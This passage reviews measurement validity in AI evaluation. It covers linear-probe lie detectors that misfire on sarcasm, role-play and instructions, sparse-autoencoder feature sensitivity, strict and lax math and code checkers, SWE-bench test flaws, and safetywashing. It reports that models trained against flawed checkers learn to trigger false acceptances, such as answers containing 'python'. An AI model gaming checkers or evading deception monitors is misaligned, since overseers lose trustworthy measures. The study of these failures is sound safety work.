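Researchers can control for a correlated feature if they have identified it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which preserved any advantage from knowing the position and removed everything else. All 50 probes in the main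 analysis beat this control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. Position therefore does not fully explain their success, though some other feature might.

### Sarcasm, games and rehearsals

Deception probes can look very accurate in ordinary tests. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on types of deception absent from the training data. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these probes on answers from Llama 3.3 70B that resembled deception but were not meant to mislead. One probe was trained on instruction pairs and the other on role-play in which a character had a reason to lie.

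In some tests the model completed a sentence sarcastically, played a game of "wrong answers only", or spoke as a medieval peasant or a visiting alien. In others it worked with a lie someone else had supplied, such as by rehearsing the part of a student whose line was "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week", or translating a worker's false excuse into Spanish. Gupta and colleagues labelled every answer honest, so any answer a detector flagged counted as a false positive.

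Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the answers in the tests of sarcasm, wrong answers, counterfactuals and recital, so their true negative rate on those tests was at most 13%. They flagged less than 36% of the alien's answers, the paraphrases and the translations. The role-play probe flagged 96% of the peasant's answers, while the instruction-pair probe flagged 4%.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play, false information or text about deception, and don't distinguish lies from an actor's lines. The differences between tests narrow down these possibilities somewhat. Falsehood alone does not seem to trigger the instruction-pair probe, since it flagged almost none of the peasant's answers, which included the claim that the human eye can see evil spirits. Deceptive content alone is not enough either, because most of the paraphrases and translations went unflagged.

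Some of the lower rates may have simpler causes. In the published example, the alien's answer that Russia is the largest country on Earth is true. The example paraphrase surrounds the lie with remarks such as "Here's a paraphrased version of the response", which could have diluted the signal because the tests averaged the probe's score over the whole answer. The exact rates also depend on the flagging threshold. They apply to two probes on one model, and Gupta and colleagues caution that other probes may behave differently.

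### When a role-played falsehood counts as a lie

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, use the opposite definition. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a character. Their reason is that a user receives the same false information either way. A probe that flags a peasant's belief in evil spirits therefore makes an error by Gupta and colleagues' definition but is correct by this one. Someone has to decide whether the construct is falsehood or an intention to mislead before calculating a false positive rate.

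One dataset contained 8,916 answers from three models playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a phrenologist and a citizen from *Star Trek*. Each question had a true answer from the ordinary assistant and a false one from the character. At first, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could separate true answers from false ones by detecting the character prompt. Placing both answers after the character prompt removed that clue.

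A further test separated truth from following instructions by pairing a correct answer in the wrong format with a wrong answer in the right format. For the instruction to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC near 0 means the probe nearly always ranked the false answer as more honest than the true one.

| What the probe trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Truth against obedience |
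|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| A follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

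The follow-up probe did worst of these when both answers came after the character prompt, although its designers had tried to remove one obvious clue. The training data in *Did you lie?* (2026) include both models that confess after lying and models that deny having lied, so the answer to the follow-up question is not "yes" after every lie.

von Klinski and colleagues attribute the failures to features that accompany truth in the training data. Models learn to be honest, so a dishonest answer usually breaks a rule, and a probe can end up detecting disobedience. True answers are also usually the ones a model is more likely to give. Two more tests reversed the usual relationship between truth and likelihood, and between truth and the beliefs of the character being played. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests.

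Their own probe trains on true and false statements, together with questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer. The false answer to these questions is both obedient and more likely, so the probe can't identify truth by detecting obedience or likelihood. The perfect score on obedience is unsurprising because the training data targeted that problem. The 0.976 on the characters is better evidence because the probe had not trained on them. However, its labels depend only on whether an answer is factually correct, so it would probably flag sarcasm too.

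The list of irrelevant features is also incomplete. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when true and false answers both followed the character prompt, so a feature not on the list must have caused its errors there.

### The instruction or the lie

To test whether a probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions detects the instruction itself, researchers can keep the instructions and remove the lie. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. He put an honest or a deceptive instruction in the prompt and inserted a reply that stated no value. None of these replies was a lie, but probes still separated the two instructions with an AUC of 0.989 to 1.000.

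In that test, every test example shared a round of the game with training examples. When Jayabahu held out whole rounds and wordings of the instruction, the AUC fell to between 0.66 and 0.95. The probes could still detect the instruction to some extent, but the near-perfect figures overstated how well they would do so on new rounds and wordings. The experiment shows that a probe can score highly on instruction pairs without detecting any lie, but not that published probes detect only the instruction.

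Jayabahu also gives a formula for how often the two possible targets agree. Let d_honest and d_deceptive be the shares of answers that are lies under each instruction, in cases where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. If both instructions occur equally often, then

agreement = ½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

In one setting, Llama 3.1 8B lied 11.8% of the time when instructed to be honest and 68.8% when instructed to deceive. Its answers therefore matched the instruction in 78.5% of cases, and the other 21.5% could show whether a probe detected lies or instructions. If a model always obeyed, every answer would match the instruction, and there would be no way to tell a lie detector from an instruction detector. When Jayabahu looked only at answers given under the deceptive instruction, two of the five wordings had enough lies and honest answers to compare. The AUCs for distinguishing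 lies from honest answers were 0.607 and 0.080.

The same ambiguity can make it look as if a model no longer represents the truth. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to tell a secret value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the correct answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be reading either. On rival cases, that probe's average AUC for the true value was 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of case reached 1.000, so the true value was still in the activations. However, the second probe had about twice as much training data, and it may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt, which stated the value outright.

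Results outside this game also suggest that probes depend heavily on how researchers elicit the lies. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that probes trained on instructed deception were worse at detecting spontaneous deception than probes trained on it. The directions for the two kinds of deception were related but far from identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions, where 1 means identical and chance was 0.011. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) varied the wording and length of the honest and dishonest prompts used for training, and found that the choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC among about 2,000 probes tested on the same data.

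A test can stop a probe from relying on differences between prompts by getting an honest answer and a lie from the same prompt. *Telling FIBS* (2026) first asks a multiple-choice question ten times and keeps it only if the model gives the same answer every time. It then adds a hint towards another answer and samples up to 16 responses, looking for one where the model keeps its original answer and one where it switches. The hint is the same for both responses, so detecting it cannot help a probe tell them apart. This method produced 197 to 601 usable questions per model.

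### Features found without labels

A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a model's activations without being told what to look for. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features:

activations ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ is how strongly it fires. Training penalises the total strength of the features, so most are zero for any given text. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 fired on each token.

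Researchers name a feature by looking at the text on which it fires, so a poor name can make a consistent feature look unspecific. Templeton and colleagues called a feature specific if the concept in its name was reliably present when it fired. They chose four features that were easy to interpret, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and collected about 1,000 activations of each. Claude 3 Opus rated how well each text matched the feature's description, and the researchers checked some of the ratings by hand.

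Text that strongly activated a feature always matched the feature's description well, but weaker activations were less specific. For example, the bridge feature fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues suggest that weak activations may represent related ideas or less confidence, or may result from flaws in the autoencoder. They were not very concerned, because the strongest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. The four features are not a representative sample, but randomly chosen features were also rated more specific than randomly chosen neurons.

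This measure of specificity is closer to precision, the share of firings that are correct, than to the true negative rate. For a rare concept, precision is the stricter standard. Suppose a concept appears in 100 of a million passages, and a feature fires on 90 of those 100. If it also fires on 10 other passages, its precision is 90%. If it instead fires on 0.1% of the other passages, or about 1,000, its precision is only 8%, although its true negative rate is still 99.9%.

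Looking only at text where a feature fires also leaves out similar text where it should not fire. Templeton and colleagues checked similar text by hand for a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python code. It also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. They concluded that the feature represented errors in code, not typos in general.

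### Whether a feature fires when it should

Precision does not measure how many examples of a concept a feature misses. A feature that fired on only one in ten mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge could still have perfect precision. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity, which does account for missed examples, harder to measure, partly because unbiased examples of a concept are difficult to generate. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge feature fired on the beginning of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages.

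Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a method that works for thousands of features. A test based on a feature's description can fail because the description is wrong, so they leave the description out:

1. Collect 15 short passages on which the feature fires.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten similar passages.
3. Run the new passages through the model and check whether the feature fires.
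4. Report the share of passages on which it does.

One study measured the sensitivity of features, meaning the share of similar passages on which a feature fires, in an autoencoder with about a million features trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Chance may explain some of the 82, because a feature that fires on 80% of similar text would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time when tested on ten independent passages. Such a feature would almost never score 0.2 or less, so the 23 are firmer evidence that a feature can be easy to interpret and still miss most similar text.

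A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check this, people compared passages with a feature's original examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that did not activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One possible cause is feature absorption, in which a feature for mathematics doesn't fire on algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead. A researcher who checked only the mathematics feature could wrongly conclude that the text contained no mathematics.

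These averages cover only features that fired often enough to supply 15 examples and that still fired on shortened versions of those examples. These requirements excluded 79% of the features sampled from the largest autoencoders and 51% from the smaller ones, so the results may not hold for rarer features or features that need more context.

The method also measures a feature's sensitivity only to text like its own examples, which may not cover everything the feature's name suggests. If a feature named "lying" fired only on lies told in role-play, GPT-4.1-mini would write more role-played lies, and the feature could score 1.0 while missing every other kind of lie.

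## When does more specificity make a measure less valid?

A feature that fired only on role-played lies would respond to nothing irrelevant, but it would miss most of what lying covers.

An increase in specificity can't by itself reduce validity. Messick counted construct-irrelevant variance as a threat to validity, so specificity is part of validity, and removing irrelevant variance while leaving everything else unchanged always helps. But few changes to a measure remove only irrelevant variance. A stricter scoring rule or a statistical correction may also remove part of the construct, and with it some of the score's power to predict outcomes people care about. Making tasks tidy enough to grade reliably can also make them unlike real work.

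How much such a loss matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a property of the inference drawn from a score, not of the test. They ask researchers to state the inference, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and limit the inference to what the evidence supports. For example, Salaudeen and colleagues regard success on olympiad problems as reasonable evidence that a system can do textbook linear algebra, but much weaker evidence of human-level mathematical reasoning. Narrowing a test to algebra would strengthen the evidence for the claim about linear algebra but weaken it for the claim about reasoning.

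### A narrow test against a broad one

Suppose a construct has two parts, C = C1 + C2. For a coding assistant, C1 might be writing code that works and C2 writing code that other people can maintain. A broad test scores both parts but also picks up an irrelevant influence N, so its score is C1 + C2 + N. A narrow test scores C1 and nothing else. Let C1, C2 and N be independent, with a variance of 1 for each part of the construct and v for N. The correlations with the whole construct are then

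broad test: 2 / (√2 × √(2 + v)) = √(2 / (2 + v))

narrow test: 1 / √2 = 0.707

An evaluator who can score the two parts separately can also add them with less weight on the contaminated one. The best weight for C2 + N is 1/(1 + v), which gives a correlation of √((2 + v) / (2 + 2v)).

| Variance of N | Broad test | Narrow test | Two scores, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.707 | 1.000 |
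| 1 | 0.816 | 0.707 | 0.866 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.816 |
| 3 | 0.632 | 0.707 | 0.791 |

When v = 1, a third of the broad test's variance is irrelevant, but it still measures the construct better than the perfectly specific narrow test. The two tests are equally good at v = 2, and the narrow test is better when v is higher.

The narrow test loses less validity when the parts of the construct are positively correlated. If C1 and C2 correlate at ρ, the two tests are equally valid when v = 2 − 2ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the narrow test correlates with the construct at 0.866, and the broad test is less valid once v exceeds 1. A narrow test may therefore measure a broad construct quite well among language models of very different sizes, because their abilities mostly rise together. Relying on a narrow test is riskier when comparing a few leading models of similar ability.

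Psychologists call this the trade-off between bandwidth and fidelity. According to the *Encyclopedia of Personality and Individual Differences*, Cronbach and Gleser suggested in 1957 that broad measures can predict broad outcomes, such as overall job performance, with moderate validity. The best possible prediction requires a closer match between measure and outcome, such as using a verbal reasoning test to predict results in one school subject. For someone who only needed to know C1 in the example, the narrow test would have a correlation of 1 and the broad test would have a correlation of 0.577 at v = 1.

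The dispute resurfaced in research on hiring. In *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection*, Ones and Viswesvaran (1996) questioned the common assumption that employers should prefer narrow personality measures, and argued for broad ones when the aim is to predict overall job performance. A reply, *Narrow reasoning about the use of broad personality measures for personnel selection*, argued that using several narrow measures together is always better than combining them into a single score, and cited Ones and Viswesvaran's own data as support.

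The last column of the table supports the reply, because two separate scores do at least as well as either single test. But the evaluator needs to have a second score and to know roughly how contaminated it is in order to weight it. If nobody has built a test of maintainability, the choice is between the first two columns.

### Adjusting away the quality

Controlling for length is the usual way to stop a preference score from rewarding padding. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives "superficial fluency or verbosity" as a source of construct-irrelevant variance. The word "superficial" is important because some answers are long because they contain more correct content, and controlling for length can remove credit for that content too.

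Statisticians distinguish two kinds of variable that an analyst might control for. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If harder questions tended to go to system B, difficulty would influence both which system answered and how people voted, so controlling for it would make the comparison fairer. A mediator is a step through which the cause affects the outcome. If system A has more knowledge, its answers contain more correct points and get longer, and voters prefer them. Controlling for a mediator removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

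When two systems answer the same prompts, answer length can't be a confounder in the strict sense, because each system determines the length of its own answers. The evaluator needs to know whether the extra words improve an answer or just pad it, and can't tell this from a word count.

Suppose a correct point takes 50 words. Each extra correct point raises the log-odds of A winning by 0.3, and each extra 100 words raises them by 0.2, whatever the words contain. The table compares two cases in which A's answers are 100 words longer on average, though the length gap varies from prompt to prompt. The raw and deserved win rates are for a prompt with the average gap.

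| What the extra 100 words contain | Raw win rate | Adjusted for length | Deserved win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 55.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Two correct points | 69.0% | 50.0% | 64.6% |

In the second case, every extra 100 words comes with two correct points. The regression has no variable for correctness, so it attributes the whole 0.8 to length, although 0.6 comes from the points and only 0.2 from the words. Removing the 0.8 therefore also removes the lead that A earned with its correct points.

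An experiment can separate the two effects. If the evaluator pads a sample of answers without adding content and finds that 100 extra words add 0.2, the right correction is to subtract 0.2 and keep the other 0.6. The padding must add only words, but annotators who judged elaborated sentences often disagreed about whether the elaboration had changed the claim. An evaluator who can't run the experiment can at least report the raw and adjusted figures together. In the second case, the deserved win rate lies between them.

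### Checkers that reject correct answers

Strict scoring can cause a similar loss. Most mathematical benchmarks compare a model's final answer with a reference answer, using either handwritten rules or a language model as the checker. Developers also use these checkers to compute rewards when training models on mathematics.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers from a strong open reasoning model. Over 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct. However, the rules accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on one set of difficult problems. For example, rules have trouble matching answers in different units, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". GPT-4o labeled the answers, and its labels agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 examples.

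The rules rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only those models can solve. A strict checker therefore underestimates the best models most, so error rates again differ between systems. Even a checker that never accepted a wrong answer could distort a ranking in this way.

Language models are more flexible checkers, but they can make the opposite error. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports the errors of both kinds of checker on 500 answers to problems from the standard MATH benchmark.

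| Checker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Effect on the reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 52 | 0 | 10.4 points too low |
| Language model | 81 | 168 | 17.4 points too high |

In one case, the rules rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was written as the equivalent fraction 448/15625. In another, the language model accepted a garbled reply that was mostly empty answer boxes.

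The paper gives these errors as shares of all 500 answers, which makes the language model look better than it was. The model rejected 81 correct answers, so at most 419 of the 500 were wrong. It accepted at least 40% of the wrong answers, so its true negative rate was at most 60%.

This language model was worse than the rules at both accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, so choosing the rules involved no trade-off. One set of rules can also be worse than another at both. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes two rule-based checkers that made more errors of both kinds than the alternatives. A good language model can also do well at both, at least on easy cases. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost* (2026), a model with 20 billion parameters graded 114 constructed answers. It rejected no correct answers and accepted one wrong answer, which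 was blank.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checkers that reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and language models mostly err by accepting wrong ones, but there are exceptions. One reward model used as a checker accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The paper concludes that which error a checker tends to make depends on what it tests and who built it, and can't be predicted from whether it is a program or a model.

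Many wrongful rejections have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four rule-based checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers within their stated scope. Two of these checkers were the same library with different settings, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the cases they both checked. With the library's default setting, white space and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures. Even a full stop after a correct answer could cause a rejection. These acceptance rates don't show how many correct answers would be wrongly rejected on a benchmark, because real models don't produce each kind of rewriting equally often.

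A program that ignores the full stop accepts more correct answers without accepting more wrong ones, but loosening a numerical tolerance can let in more of both. One of Xin's checkers accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference, which lets a reasonable rounding such as 3.1416 pass for π. It also accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or above, such as 10,001 for 10,000, though it rejected such answers for smaller references. Tightening the tolerance would stop these false acceptances but reject some legitimate rounding. Requiring an exact match for whole-number references and keeping the tolerance for other references would avoid most errors of both kinds, because it uses a fact about the question that the single tolerance ignored.

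Whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question and the scoring criterion (*AutoVerifier*, 2026), so no rule can settle every case in advance. If an exam asks for a fraction in its lowest terms, 0.028672 is wrong, and a checker that accepts it doesn't measure part of what the exam tests.

### Tests that reject working code

Coding benchmarks can reject good work for the same reason. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove problems with unfair tests from a larger set, which left 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many unfair tests remained. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of those problems.

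| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem never mentions |
| Tests check behaviour the problem doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The tests cover three faults in a function, but the description covers only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

According to OpenAI's summary, at least 59.4% of the audited problems have tests that reject correct solutions. Its detailed account attributes the 59.4% more broadly to flaws in the tests, the problem description or both. The first two rows, which clearly involve rejecting correct solutions, add up to 54.3%.

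Neither figure applies to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model had trouble with, and unfair tests can cause such trouble. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no legitimate solution could pass those 82 and all the other problems were sound, the highest score a model could earn honestly would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left little room to measure real improvement.

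Some models passed unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem did not specify, but the model's written reasoning included when the software's developers had introduced it. The overly strict tests therefore made the benchmark less specific as well as less sensitive, because a model that remembered the original fix could pass where an equally good programmer without that memory would fail.

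Another study found an error in the opposite direction. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of software used in the benchmark reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents, without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR scaled the results to allow for this inconsistency. After the adjustment, the agents' success rate was still 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the benchmark's automated tests, and about half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

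METR also had maintainers look at a few patches that the tests had rejected. They found a valid patch for only one of 27 problems, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. The difference is partly because OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 often failed. The two also used different standards. If a patch fixes the bug but the code is clumsy, the tests are wrong to reject it when the construct is working code, but right to reject it when the construct is code a maintainer would accept.

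Automated tests treat every system the same and are unaffected by a reviewer's taste, but they are less realistic because they don't measure code quality, which was one of the maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually get to revise.

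OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as an alternative, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and a review by engineers found 249. Overly strict tests were again a common fault, but some tests were too lax and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose lax tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the other review. Loosening or tightening all the tests would therefore fix some tasks and make others worse.

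### Should a safety score exclude capability?

Many safety scores rise with general capability, as Ren and colleagues showed in *Safetywashing*. One possible response is to predict each model's safety score from its capability and keep only what is left over:

remainder = safety score − (a + b × capability score)

Subtracting the effect of general capability from a safety score is meant to prevent safetywashing, where capability gains are presented as safety progress. If a score rises only because a larger model interprets the questions more accurately, the score left after subtraction stays flat.

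The argument against removing competence from a measure of safety is that safe behaviour often requires competence. A model that gives medical advice has to know that two drugs interact dangerously before it can warn anyone. If the safety of its advice is the sum of its knowledge and its care in using that knowledge, a measure that excludes knowledge leaves out part of what makes the advice safe.

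| Model | Knowledge | Care | Safety of its advice | After subtracting knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

Subtraction reverses the ranking and puts model B, which is more careful, above model A, even though patients would be safer with model A. The remaining score may measure care more specifically, but it no longer covers everything that makes the advice safe.

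A regression can also remove some of the care, because it attributes to capability everything that rises with capability. This is the same mistake as attributing correct content to length. Suppose the developers of the most knowledgeable models also do the most safety training, so care tends to rise by half a point for each point of knowledge. The regression will then estimate b as 1.5 instead of 1, and the remainder will omit the effect of that training.

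Which argument holds depends on the claim. A hospital choosing between A and B needs the full score, because both ignorance and carelessness in a model can harm its patients. The full score is a poor guide to whether a developer's safety training worked. Testing the same model before and after the training is better than subtraction, because the model's knowledge changes little in between. Honesty as a construct excludes knowledge, and MASK separates the two case by case, without assuming that everything that rises with capability is irrelevant.

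### Choosing between false credit and missed credit

An evaluator can sometimes improve both properties at once by giving the measure better evidence, for example by ignoring a stray full stop or asking a second checker about doubtful cases. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid in which a language model rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. The hybrid recognised about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct. Models trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3% on six mathematical benchmarks, against 55.0% with the rules alone, but training took about a quarter longer.

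To find such improvements, the evaluator has to test both whether the checker accepts valid solutions and whether it rejects invalid ones. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, confirmed that its checkers accepted the reference solutions and 85 alternative solutions, and rejected 21 empty submissions. The alternative solutions are the useful part of this test because they would expose a checker that accepts only its own reference solution. The empty submissions are a weak test of whether the checkers reject invalid solutions, since almost any checker should reject an empty submission.

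Moving a threshold adds no evidence. It only moves the measure along its curve of sensitivity against specificity, so the evaluator has to decide which error is worse. Let F be the cost of crediting a wrong answer, M the cost of rejecting a correct one, and p the probability that an answer is correct given everything the checker knows. Accepting the answer risks a cost of (1 − p) × F, and rejecting it risks p × M. Accepting is therefore better when

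p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. If false credit is four times as costly, it is 80%.

To choose between two finished checkers, the evaluator also needs the share of answers that are correct, π. A strict checker is better than a lenient one when

F × (1 − π) × (gain in true negative rate) > M × π × (loss in sensitivity)

Suppose the strict checker has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a true negative rate of 0.99, and the lenient one has 0.95 and 0.90. The table shows their errors on 1,000 answers.

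| Correct answers | Strict: missed / false credit | Lenient: missed / false credit | Strict is better if false credit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 / 9 | 5 / 90 | more than 0.12 times a missed credit |
| 500 | 75 / 5 | 25 / 50 | more than 1.1 times |
| 900 | 135 / 1 | 45 / 10 | more than 10 times |

A strict checker that suits a weak model can therefore be the wrong choice for a strong one. The choice also depends on which kind of error would do more harm. A developer testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon should worry most about missed credit, because rejecting correct answers would make the model look less dangerous than it is. A company deciding whether to let an agent change its software without review should worry more about false credit.

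Training complicates the rule, because the model being trained can learn to produce the checker's errors. Gupta and Joshi note that some researchers advise developers to prioritise precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, while others advise maximising Youden's J, which counts both error rates equally. If the errors are random, J determines roughly how fast a model learns, but false acceptances still do somewhat more damage than false rejections. In one code-checking experiment they cite, a model trained with mostly false rejections scored 16.0 and one trained with mostly false acceptances scored 14.6, although J was 0.3 in both cases. A model trained without checking errors scored 20.8.

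The difference is far larger when a model can learn what triggers a false acceptance. In another experiment in the survey, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and a model trained against it reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The harm from such an error depends on how often the model produces the trigger after training, which a test on ordinary answers can't measure. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a checker without reference answers whose true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the models it checked became stronger.
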